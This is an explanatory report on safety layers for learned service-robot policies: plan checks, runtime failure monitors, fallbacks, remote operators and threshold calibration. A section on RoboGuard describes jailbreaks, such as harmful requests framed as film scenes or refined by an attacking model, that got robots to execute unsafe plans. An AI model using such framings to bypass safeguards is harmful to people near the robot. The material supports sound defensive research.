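# Runtime monitoring and human fallback as safety layers for service robots

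## Why a capable robot still needs safety layers around it

A service robot does useful tasks for people or organisations, such as cleaning, carrying goods or helping with care. The robotics vocabulary of ISO, the international standards body, applies the term to both personal and professional use (ISO, 2021). *Definition Service Robots 2026*, from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), notes that the current edition dropped the 2012 edition's exclusion of industrial automation. A mobile machine that carries parts through a factory can therefore now count as a service robot. In a distinction that matters for safety, IFR's statistics separate consumer robots, which laypeople can set up and run safely without training, from professional service robots, which need a trained operator.

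Older service robots follow motions and rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones increasingly run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Learned policies can fold clothes and make coffee, but they sometimes fail, in ways their builders cannot list beforehand. Developers therefore combine them with software that checks plans and monitors the robot, controllers that stop it, people who can take over remotely, and logs.

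### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes instructions in ordinary language. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) writes it as a function, a = π(o, ℓ, q), where o is one or more camera images, ℓ is the instruction, q is the current state of the robot's joints and a is the resulting action. Developers train the function on recorded demonstrations. Each recording, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, pairs images and movements with an instruction, and the model learns to predict the movement from the images and instruction. The goal enters the function only through the wording of ℓ, and the function does not compute whether the robot has achieved it, for example whether a table it was told to clear is actually clear.

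*MobileManiBench* (2026) describes one such pipeline. An encoder converts two colour images and two depth images, from cameras on the robot's head and wrist, into lists of numbers. A short command such as "open faucet" is converted similarly. Another module combines these results with the robot's state and outputs 16 actions at a time, called an action chunk.

Predicting actions in chunks keeps the robot moving while the model computes, but slows its response. According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI*, the VLA π0 predicts 50 actions at a time. Depending on the robot's control rate, it carries out 16 of them in 0.8 seconds or 25 in 0.5 seconds before it predicts again. New camera images do not change the actions during that time unless something interrupts the sequence. If a child reaches for a cup just after a prediction, the policy's movement continues for half a second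 or more, so stopping the arm sooner requires a mechanism outside the policy.

### What changes outside the factory

Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), lists the factors that disrupt current vision-language-action models: the shape, position and appearance of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and irrelevant features of the scene. A factory can hold most of these constant and keep people away from the robot. When BMW tried a humanoid on sheet-metal work in South Carolina, it put up extra barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

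In a living room, chairs move, the light changes through the day, and new mugs appear. A toddler, a dog, or a visitor who has never seen the robot may be within reach, and nobody present has had any training. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. He would keep them away from small children altogether.

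Learned policies can work in unfamiliar homes. *π0.5* (2025) reports consistent success on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in three real homes that were not in its VLA's training data. But simple arithmetic shows how far this is from dependable work in thousands of homes.

### Ten steps at 99%

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 home robots, each robot clears a table 20 times a day, for a total of 2,000 tasks. Each task takes ten steps, such as driving to the table, finding a plate and grasping it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed step spoils the task, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. About one task in ten therefore fails, which is roughly 200 a day across the fleet and two a day per robot. A 99% success rate per step is generous, given that the robot maker Figure reports completing 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar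 homes.

A better model helps a great deal.

| Success per step | Success per ten-step task | Failed tasks a day, out of 2,000 | One robot fails about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | about 190 | twice a day |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | about 20 | every 5 days |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | about 2 | every 50 days |

Cutting the failure rate per step tenfold cuts failed tasks nearly tenfold, but never to zero. The fleet can also grow faster than the model improves. For example, 1,000 robots that succeed at 99.9% of steps produce as many failures as 100 robots that succeed at 99%.

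*V-CAGE* (2026) trained the VLA π0.5 on four long simulated tasks and ran each 100 times. The policy packed stationery successfully every time but completed a checkout task only 54% of the time. Success fell as the tasks grew longer because one missed grasp made the whole attempt fail. On simulated tasks that chain up to 16 skills, *LiLo-VLA* (2026) measured an average success rate of 28% for π0.5 and 69% for its own method, which uses a conventional motion planner to bring the arm close to the object and a VLA only for the fine handling. The margin deserves some caution because the developers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that the system around a learned policy can matter as much as the policy.

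Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their success rates can overestimate or underestimate how often the whole task succeeds. Agia observes that behaviours which work well singly often fail in sequence, since one step can leave an object where the next cannot handle it. The product is then too optimistic. Failures may also cluster. If most of them come from a few dark kitchens, the fleet's average success rate is higher than the product predicts, but the households with those kitchens have a robot that hardly works.

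The same arithmetic shows how much detecting failures can help. Suppose the robot detects every failed step and retries it once, with the same 99% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the fleet's failed tasks drop from about 190 a day to two, with no change in the model. If the robot detects only half of its failed steps, about 100 tasks a day still fail. These figures are best cases, because the cause of the first failure often remains on the second try. A glass that was too transparent for the cameras will still be too transparent, and a robot that has broken a plate cannot retry the step.

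### Failing, harming and not noticing

The number of tasks a robot fails doesn't show how often it injures people. A robot that halts halfway to the sink with a plate in its gripper has failed without hurting anyone, while one that clears the whole table but knocks a toddler over on the way has completed its task. Sometimes reducing harm requires accepting more failures. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets the arm's motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes. This stop abandons the task for the sake of safety, and it can interrupt runs that would have gone well. Adding such a stop might make a fleet safer while increasing the number of failed tasks it reports.

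Either kind of event can also pass unnoticed. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. If the gripper closes without securing the cup and nothing detects the miss, the robot carries out the remaining steps with an empty gripper, and the log may show a completed task. *HELM* (2026) looked for such behaviour in simulation. Its annotators reviewed 83 failed runs of the VLA model OpenVLA and attributed 33% of the failures to infeasible or wrong actions that the robot carried out without any check. They attributed another 26% to robots that continued after a failure and so caused further ones.

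A better model does not reduce all kinds of failure at the same rate. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts failed tasks tenfold, but the effect on harm depends on which failures disappear. If clumsy grasps become rare but falls stay as frequent as before, injuries may hardly decrease. Unnoticed failures could even do more damage than before, because a household that sees one failure a week has less reason to check the robot's work than one that sees two a day.

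### The layers, in the order in which they act

Robotics has an established way to use controllers that perform well but are hard to prove safe. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this approach assured autonomy. The capable controller may run only while a monitor confirms that the system is inside a region where the safety conditions can be met. A simpler, more conservative controller takes over outside that region. For a service robot, this approach expands to six layers.

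1. The plan check takes in the steps that the robot intends to carry out, together with rules about the home and the task, and returns an approved, corrected or rejected plan.
2. The runtime monitor takes in sensor readings and the policy's predicted actions while the robot works, and raises an alarm when failure or danger looks likely.
3. The automatic fallback takes in that alarm, or a direct trigger such as unexpected contact, and brings the robot under a simpler controller or into a safe state, a condition that it can hold without endangering anyone.
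4. The help request takes in a problem that the software could not solve and sends a person a question, with the images needed to answer it.
5. The remote operator receives the question and a live view, and returns a decision, some guidance or direct control of the robot's movements.
6. The record takes in sensor data, alarms, commands and interventions from all the other layers, and yields an account of what the robot did and why.

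Suppose that one of the 100 robots misses a plate. The plan check found no problem because the plan was sound. The monitor raises an alarm because the gripper has closed further than the plate's thickness allows, and the fallback lowers the arm and holds it still. After a second miss, the robot sends a help request. A remote operator sees that the plate is stuck to a placemat, guides the gripper to the other edge, and hands control back. The system records the whole episode so that developers can find out whether placemats cause trouble elsewhere. In a dangerous situation, such as a child grabbing the arm, contact has to trigger the stop directly, and a person learns of it afterwards.

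*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a similar sequence that starts with admitting a proposed action and continues through enforcement, intervention, rollback and audit. It traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, an older design in which a well-verified controller can override a better-performing but less verified one. It adds that standards for industrial and service robots already require monitoring, an emergency stop and human override.

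Adding safety layers helps less when the layers can fail for the same reason. Suppose a monitor misses one failure in ten, and so does an operator watching the same camera. Together they would miss only one in a hundred if their misses were independent, but a dirty lens can make both miss the same failure. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore checks whether each serious hazard has at least one barrier that works without the learned policy, such as a mechanical limit, a certified stop, or a separately controlled force limit. If a hazard has no such barrier, people's safety still depends on the policy.

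### How long people will have to stand by

Developers of home robots tend to treat human support as temporary. Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco while technicians supervise remotely. Its head, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that he expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029. 1X, the maker of the home robot NEO, lets owners book a company expert who remotely guides the robot through chores it has not learned. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, each session also trains the model, so the robot should need less help the next time. Recent research progress gives this view some support. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general model that handles images and text, to a library of ready-made skills on a humanoid. The system tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training for that room.

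Goldberg disputes the date and expects home robots to need another decade. Agia's objection applies whatever the date, because everyday surroundings keep changing and a deployed policy will sooner or later meet a situation it handles wrongly, however much data it was trained on. Agia points to self-driving cars, which became reliable through many mechanisms around the models rather than through any single model. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of testing. Tests and proofs hold only under their assumptions, which a degraded sensor or an unforeseen room can break, so something has to monitor the robot as it works and switch to a fallback when those assumptions fail.

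The two sides are partly talking about different layers. Koch means the technicians, while Agia and Zheng and colleagues chiefly mean monitoring and fallback, and their arguments do not require a person permanently on call for every robot. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the hypothetical fleet fails two tasks a day, which one person could handle alongside other work. The harder issue is that technicians currently do more than help with failed tasks. At Tau, by Koch's account, they also watch that people and robots do not come too close, and they can switch a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. Withdrawing them would remove a monitor and a fallback as well as the help, unless software had taken over both jobs by then.

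Experience so far cannot show whether software is ready for that. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reports that eight robots did nearly 100 cleanings in about 160 hours of work, with people steering them live. The hypothetical fleet of 100 robots would match those hours on its first morning. Gao and colleagues give a rule of thumb: after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. By that rule, 100 cleanings without an injury would show only that the injury rate is below about 3% per cleaning. To show that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in harm, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless tasks in a row, which would take all 100 robots fifteen days.

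## Hybrid planning: checking what the robot intends to do

The plan check happens before the robot moves. It is part of hybrid planning, in which a learned model proposes steps and an explicit component, such as a planner, a behaviour tree or a rule checker, orders or approves them. The proposals often come from a large language model, which is trained to predict text and can turn "clear the table" into a list of steps. After "pick up the glass", the model is likely to write "put the glass in the dishwasher" whether or not the dishwasher is open, because predicting text does not involve checking the door. If the door is closed, a robot following this plan will at best stop in front of it and at worst push the glass against it.

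Other plans are feasible but dangerous, such as carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* cites SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for robot task planning, on which the most safety-conscious system refused only 10% of hazardous tasks.

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) adds that learned planners struggle with complex numerical constraints and usually lack formal verification, a proof that a plan satisfies stated rules. Symbolic planners, which search over actions that engineers have defined in logic, allow such proofs but cannot handle anything the engineers left out. Hybrid planning uses a learned model to handle a wide range of requests and a symbolic component to guarantee that plans satisfy the rules.

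### From an instruction to the next step

Suppose someone tells one of the 100 home robots to put a glass in the dishwasher. The language model proposes steps from a fixed list of skills. A checker compares these steps with each skill's preconditions and with rules that apply throughout the home. If the plan passes, the robot executes one skill and uses its sensors to check whether the skill had the expected effect. If so, the checker tests the next step against the updated facts, since someone may have closed a door in the meantime. Otherwise, the robot retries, or the model receives the failed condition and proposes a new plan. When the attempts run out or an important fact remains unclear, the robot sends a help request.

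Robotics researchers described much of this loop before language models were added to it. In *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots*, Walker, Jiang and colleagues (2019) called for planners that can resolve ambiguous commands by talking with the user and explain after a failure how the surroundings differed from the robot's model of them. They also wanted planners to include steps that gather missing information, because a robot never has a complete list of what is in a home.

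The loop requires software that can start and stop each skill as a unit. *RoboNeuron* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a software layer that lets a language model call a VLA as a tool. Each long-running module is a separate process, and a stop command waits a limited time before ending the process by force. Ending a process only stops new commands, so the arm still needs a controller that brings it to rest.

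### A glass and a closed dishwasher

Symbolic planners describe each action with an operator, which states when the action is possible and what it changes. Many use a standard notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In words, an operator for "place glass in dishwasher" might look like this:

| Part of the operator | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The gripper holds the glass. The robot is at the dishwasher. The door is open. The upper rack is out and has a free slot. |
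| Forbidden conditions | A person or pet is within reach of the rack. The glass is cracked. |
| Effects | The glass is in the slot. The gripper is empty. The slot is no longer free. |

Let s be the set of facts that currently hold, pre an action's preconditions and forb its forbidden conditions. The action is applicable if pre ⊆ s and forb ∩ s = ∅. After the action, the facts are s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add, where del contains the facts the action makes false and add those it makes true. A checker can therefore check a whole plan without executing it, by computing the facts after each step and testing whether the next step is applicable.

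The language model proposes four steps: drive to the table, grasp the glass, drive to the dishwasher, and place the glass in it. The first three pass. At the fourth, the computed facts still include a closed door and a pushed-in rack, so the checker rejects the plan and returns the two missing preconditions. The second plan adds "open the door" and "pull out the rack" just before the last step. The checker rejects it too, because both operators require an empty gripper and the robot's only arm is holding the glass. In the third plan, the robot sets the glass on the counter, opens the door, pulls out the rack, picks the glass up again and places it in the dishwasher, so every step is applicable.

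The third plan still leaves the door open at shin height for someone to trip over. No precondition rules this out, because no single step is wrong. Rules about a whole sequence need a different notation, and many researchers use linear temporal logic. A suitable rule here is

G(door_open → F(!door_open)).

G means "at every moment", F means "at some later moment", the arrow means "implies" and the exclamation mark means "not". The formula means that whenever the dishwasher door is open, it must be closed later. The third plan breaks this rule, and adding the steps "push in the rack" and "close the door" satisfies it.

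The final plan has ten steps, while the first had four. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the longer plan lowers the chance of success from about 96% to 90%, so a rule that adds steps makes a plan somewhat less reliable. In this case, though, the shorter plan could not have worked.

### Behaviour trees and the branch that calls a person

A behaviour tree is another way to make the robot's intentions explicit. It arranges conditions and actions in a hierarchy, and each node reports success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A selector node tries its children in order until one succeeds. For the glass, a tree might look like this:

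```
Sequence: put the glass away
    Condition: nobody is within reach of the rack
    Selector: get the glass into the rack
        Action: place the glass (learned skill)
        Sequence: try once more
            Condition: the gripper still holds the glass, unbroken
            Action: place the glass from another angle
        Sequence: call a person
            Action: hold the arm still
            Action: send images and a question, await the answer
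    Condition: the glass stands in the rack
```

The robot reaches the last branch of the selector only after the first two branches have failed. If the glass breaks on the first attempt, the condition in the second branch fails and the robot calls a person straight away. While the robot waits, the last branch returns "still running", so the rest of the tree does not continue as though the glass were in place. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For example, the robot could put the glass down and move on after a time limit.

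A person can read such a tree before the robot moves, and a simple program can check that every selector containing a learned skill ends with a call for help. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, generates the tree, and a library of existing skills provides the movements. The automatic check is more useful for generated trees because they may lack the branch that calls a person.

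### Where authority over the plan lies

Hybrid designs differ in what determines the order of the steps and in what can block them.

| Design | Source of the plan | What the design enforces | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner with learned skills | A search over operators | No step starts while a precondition is recorded as false | Complete operators and correct facts |
| Language model with a rule checker | The language model | No plan that breaks a stated rule goes ahead | Rules that cover the hazard |
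| Approval by a person | Either of the above | No sensitive action starts without consent | A person who looks before agreeing |

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) takes the first approach. A vision-language model explores the scene and describes the initial state. A tree search then assembles the plan under explicit PDDL rules, so the system no longer relies on the model to infer at every step which actions are possible. However, somebody has to supply the PDDL operators.

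*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) learns operators, the preconditions and effects of each action, by trial and error. It executes a plan, proposes explanations for any errors, and keeps several candidate versions of each operator until it reaches the goal. It found the correct operators for block-stacking tasks on a real robot, even though the robot sometimes fumbled a block for reasons unrelated to the plan. Learning from failure suits conditions such as "a block must be clear before the gripper can lift it". But a failure that taught the robot "nobody is within reach of the rack" would be an injury, so people have to write such conditions in advance.

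The second approach leaves planning to the language model and attaches the rules to the skills. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, each skill has a manifest. The grasping manifest requires a visible object and a ready arm, gives a secured object as the expected result, rates the risk as medium, and lists "release and retract" as the way to undo the action. A separate software layer checks each request against the skill's manifest and the rules for the place where the robot works. It can allow the request, deny it, refer it to a person, or modify it, which avoids the need for a new plan. For example, it can reduce the force and speed of a grasp when people share the room.

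In simulation, this layer stopped 96% of unauthorised actions, while fixed rules that ignored the context stopped about 60%. It blocked no legitimate action, but permitted and forbidden requests were clearly distinct in the simulation. According to the paper, false rejections are to be expected in real use.

### RoboGuard and the rule against harming people

Zheng and colleagues consider goals such as "do not harm humans" too ambiguous to formalise precisely, because whether an action is harmful depends on who and what is in the room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with RoboGuard, a checker that derives specific rules from general ones while the robot works.

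RoboGuard has two stages. The first uses a language model separate from the planner's. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly. It receives general rules (in the main tests, to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas), the robot's available commands, and a map of regions and objects. It reasons step by step about each rule and translates it into temporal logic. If region 1 is a building site, the result might be G(!goto(region_1)), meaning the robot must never go there. The second stage uses no language model. It joins the formulas with "and", converts them into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, and runs the proposed plan through it step by step. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety specification replaces it.

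The tests focused on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person, and ran them in three simulated environments. They used 35 prompts on the real robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot executed an unsafe plan.

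| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, request presented as a film scene | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation, prompt refined by an attacking model | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker can also see RoboGuard's rules and map | not measured | 5.2% |
| Real robot, prompt refined by an attacking model | 100% | 0% |

All the harmless tasks still succeeded. The result on the real robot is less certain than it looks, because by the rule of thumb from Gao and colleagues, even 35 independent trials without a failure would leave a failure rate of up to about 9% possible, and these trials were variations on only seven requests. The robot had commands for driving, mapping, inspecting objects and talking, but not for grasping, so the tests do not show how well the method would work for an arm handling glasses. A household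 will face ordinary planner mistakes more often than hostile prompts, and the tests measured those mistakes much less thoroughly.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that complies with the formulas. The proof does not cover whether the formulas are right, which depends on the first stage. When they removed that stage's step-by-step reasoning, attacks in one set of tests succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. Some of the errors came from objects with more than one use. A rule against fetching weapons has to cover a hammer, for instance, when someone has asked for something to hurt a person with.

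### Asking a person before a sensitive action

A developer who can't write a reliable rule for an action can require a person's consent instead. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* distinguishes between requiring approval for every action and requiring it only for high-risk ones, and also lets people interrupt the robot, take control or review its work afterwards. In its simulation, the system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. The approvals were random signals, however, so the test did not measure how well people decide.

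Moncada-Ramirez, Ruiz-Sarmiento and Gonzalez-Jimenez (2026), in *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol*, tested user approval on a real mobile robot in an office. A user told it to drive to a laboratory and deliver a spoken message. On arrival, the robot paused and asked for permission to speak, because the developers had restricted speech to keep the office quiet. The user answered such requests in about three seconds on average, out of 37 seconds for a complete interaction. While the robot was driving back, the user remembered something else to say and sent a cancel command, which stopped it immediately. These figures come from a single session with a user who was already watching the screen.

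If each approval takes three seconds, approving every task would take a household in the hypothetical fleet a minute a day. Approving every step would mean answering 200 questions a day, or one every three minutes of the robot's working time. Few people would keep reading them carefully, and an approval given out of habit adds no protection. Approval therefore suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as turning on the stove or opening the front door. For the glass, it is better to ask a person only about the cases that the checker could not resolve.

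### Hybrid and purely learned control on a real arm

Direct comparisons between hybrid and purely learned systems on real robots are rare. *Learning Structured Robot Policies* gives one reason, which is that a planner produces discrete steps and a VLA produces short movements, so their outputs are hard to compare. *NS-VLA* (2026) avoids this difficulty by building explicit steps into a learned policy. It translates an instruction into a sequence of basic actions, and a pointer marks the current one. The pointer advances only when the preconditions of the next action hold, and the learned policy receives only the current part of the instruction.

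On a small myCobot arm, the developers compared this system with VLA-Adapter, a purely learned policy without such a plan. Each performed ten picking, moving and placing tasks, ten times each, with objects in random positions. The hybrid succeeded in 60% of its 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 6 to 34 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the developers tested their own method, and it included an extra stage of training that may account for part of the gain. The hybrid also failed 40% of the trials, which is far too many on simple tasks for a robot meant to work in a kitchen. The pointer never moves back, so it does not by itself let the robot repeat a grasp when an object slips later.

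How much a plan check can improve success depends on what causes the failures. *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025) tested a learned planner on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal and Toyota's household robot HSR. Most failures came from perception or execution, and planning errors accounted for less than 10%. If the hypothetical fleet's failures were distributed the same way, a perfect plan check would prevent fewer than 20 of its roughly 190 failures a day. The share of planning errors may be higher for a VLA that runs without any check on its actions, as the failures in *HELM* suggest. The main reason to check plans in a home is therefore to stop the few that would hurt someone, rather than to complete more tasks.

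### Errors that pass the check

A checker works only with the rules and facts that people and sensors supply. If nobody has written a rule that a hand-painted glass does not belong in the dishwasher, a plan to put it there passes. Wrong facts are harder to deal with than missing rules because the check then gives a false result with no sign of doubt. For example, if the rack already holds a clear glass that the camera cannot see, the record lists a free slot, the precondition looks true, and the robot pushes one glass into another. RoboGuard has the same weakness. In one of its real-world tests, the map initially contained no people, so the system produced no rule against hitting anyone. It added the rule once the robot had found a person, which would be too late if the cameras missed someone standing nearby.

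Adding preconditions does not necessarily help. If sensors detect each of five preconditions correctly 98% of the time, independently, all five are right in only about 90% of cases. Some of the errors block good plans and others let bad ones through. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that the symbolic description should represent uncertainty as well as facts. In a simple version, each condition can be true, false or unknown, and the robot gathers more information when a condition is unknown, for example by looking into the rack from the side. This slows every task with a transparent object, and it does not help when the sensors report a wrong value with high confidence.

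Many hazards also arise within a single skill. For example, the checker may approve "place glass in dishwasher" when nobody is near the rack, but two seconds later a child reaches in, and the next check comes only after the movement ends. In the simulations of *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, filters that acted only before execution detected none of the violations that began during it, as expected from their design. Catching these violations requires a monitor that runs throughout the skill. The problem is greatest for a VLA that receives "clear the table" as one instruction and produces movements until it is done, since the checker then has only one step to examine. For such policies, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* suggests limiting the movements, such as the speed of the hand or the space it may enter, or having a planner divide the task into smaller skills first.

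Dividing the task into steps helps even where the check itself catches little, because each step has an expected result that a monitor can test. Fully closed fingers are a sign of failure during "grasp plate" but normal during "return to charger", and a monitor cannot easily tell the two apart without the name of the step. Zheng and colleagues see such shared descriptions as a link between planning, monitoring and fallback. A remote operator who receives only a video of a motionless arm has to work out what the robot was trying to do, while the message "place glass: no free slot after two attempts" directs the operator's attention to the rack. The label can mislead if the learned skill has drifted into a different movement, so the operator also needs the live image.

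## Runtime monitoring: detecting failure while a learned policy runs

After the plan check approves "place glass in dishwasher", the runtime monitor tracks the arm during the seconds when the glass may slip.

Most monitors for learned policies work the same way. Each time the policy predicts new actions, the monitor reads signals such as camera images, the predicted actions, or numbers from inside the policy's network. It uses them to compute a failure score s_t, which should rise when the run begins to resemble a failing one. The monitor raises an alarm at the first time t when s_t ≥ h, where h is a threshold the developer sets in advance. The score only has to be higher in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. It need not be a probability, as Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent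 Probing*.

For example, the score might stay around 0.2 while a home robot drives to the table, climb to 0.5 as the gripper misses the rim of a plate, and reach 0.8 as the arm lifts nothing. A threshold of 0.4 would trigger an alarm before the lift, but a harmless hesitation may also trigger it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would prevent that false alarm but delay the real one.

### Signals, and the failures they miss

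Many scores compare successive action predictions. A policy usually carries out only part of an action chunk before it predicts the next, so the two chunks cover some of the same moments. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran the VLA π0 with chunks of 50 actions, of which the robot executed five. The other 45 should roughly match the first 45 of the next chunk. If the old chunk takes the gripper to the left of a vase and the new one takes it to the right, the score rises. A robot that steadily carries a plate to the wrong cupboard, or one that stands still, gets a low score because its predictions agree. FailureSpot therefore also measures the size of the predicted actions, since very small ones suggest a stuck robot and very large ones suggest thrashing.

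Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, presents FIPER, a monitor that uses two small networks for this. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs nearly match in familiar scenes and differ in unfamiliar ones, so the difference serves as a score for unfamiliarity. The score can rise when the policy is not failing, for example when it copes with a new tablecloth. It can also stay low before a failure, as when a plate slips in a kitchen where nothing looked unusual.

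In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) consider unfamiliar input alone an unreliable sign of failure for policies trained on many tasks and places. They use a small ensemble (several versions of a model trained on the same data) and measure how much the versions disagree about what to do. In their tests, this score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

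A monitor can also read the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while turning an image into movement. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAFE, a 2025 method that passes the activations from just before the final layer to a small network. Developers train this small network on runs labelled as successes or failures, so SAFE needs recorded failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. A company that buys a closed policy may also have no access to its activations.

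World models predict how a scene will change if a robot carries out given actions. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained one on successful demonstrations with surgical arms. Their monitor, FoMo-FD, compares the camera's view after a short series of actions with the model's prediction. If the gripper closes and lifts but the needle stays where it was, the failure score increases. The monitor may miss a mistaken choice, such as setting a plate down neatly in the wrong cupboard, because the plate still moves as the model predicts.

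A vision-language model can detect that a robot has gone to the wrong cupboard, because the model's prompt includes the robot's instruction. The model receives a video of the run so far and answers whether the robot is making progress. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, queried over the internet, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Newer models may be faster, but the method can still detect a mistake only once it is visible in the video.

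### Deriving the threshold from successful runs

Developers usually have many successful runs and few failures. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, can set the alarm threshold from successful runs alone, and it bounds the error rate if new runs resemble the past ones. The same method can select among candidate actions, which matters for help requests.

The bound has to apply to whole runs. Suppose a monitor checks its score 240 times during a task, and a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of the checks in successful runs exceed it. Successful runs would then average 12 checks above the threshold, and most of these runs would trigger an alarm. The calibration therefore uses only the highest score of each run, M_i = max_t s_t, because a run triggers an alarm exactly when that score reaches the threshold.

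Suppose the developer has recorded 19 successful runs and the robot is about to complete a twentieth. If all 20 runs were equally likely to have occurred in any order, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, each is equally likely to have the highest M. The chance that the new run's M exceeds the other 19 is then 1/20, or 5%. The developer can therefore set the threshold at the highest M among the 19 recorded runs, with an alarm only above it, and a successful run will cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

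For n successful runs and an error level α, sort the values of M from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold. A new successful run exceeds it only if its rank is among the top n + 1 − k of n + 1 places, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). This is at most α if

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 19. With 99 runs, k is 95, the fifth-highest score. With 18 runs, k would again be 19, but there is no nineteenth run, so the only threshold that satisfies the bound is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

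Some monitors vary the threshold during the run, because scores may normally rise while the robot grasps and fall while it drives. SAFE and FIPER set the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs plus a margin. They calibrate the margin so that a successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with the desired probability.

The guaranteed 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. For any one set, there is about a 14% chance (0.9^19) that the true rate exceeds 10%, because this happens when all 19 runs fall within the lowest 90% of scores. The guarantee also covers only successful runs, so even random scores would satisfy it, though they would detect almost no failures.

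The derivation's assumption does not hold in a new home. If the developer recorded the 19 runs in a test kitchen, a glossy worktop in someone's flat may raise the score in every run, including successful ones, and push the false alarm rate well above 5%. Podolinsky and colleagues measured this effect on simulated tasks. With a target of 20%, the false alarm rate was 19% on tasks used in the calibration and 37% on new tasks.

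Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration that uses failed runs. It accepts a threshold only if the data support, with 90% confidence, both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected in time. When the requirements were at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% timely detection, it found an acceptable threshold in only seven of 14 simulated test splits. In those seven, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false alarm limit held in five and the detection limit in four. Finding no threshold shows the developer before deployment that the monitor is not good enough. Their real robot experiments had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, too few for this method.

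### Sentinel, FIPER, FAIL-Detect and SAFE

Agia and colleagues observed that erratic behaviour and confident mistakes need different detectors, so their system, Sentinel, uses two. To detect erratic behaviour, it samples a batch of action chunks at every step and measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of successive batches. It compares batches rather than single samples because a policy may have learned several good ways around an obstacle, and two samples could differ by chance. It adds up the distances over the run, so slight but constant jitter eventually raises an alarm too. To detect confident mistakes, a vision-language model assesses progress from the video, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit. The robot stops if either detector raises an alarm.

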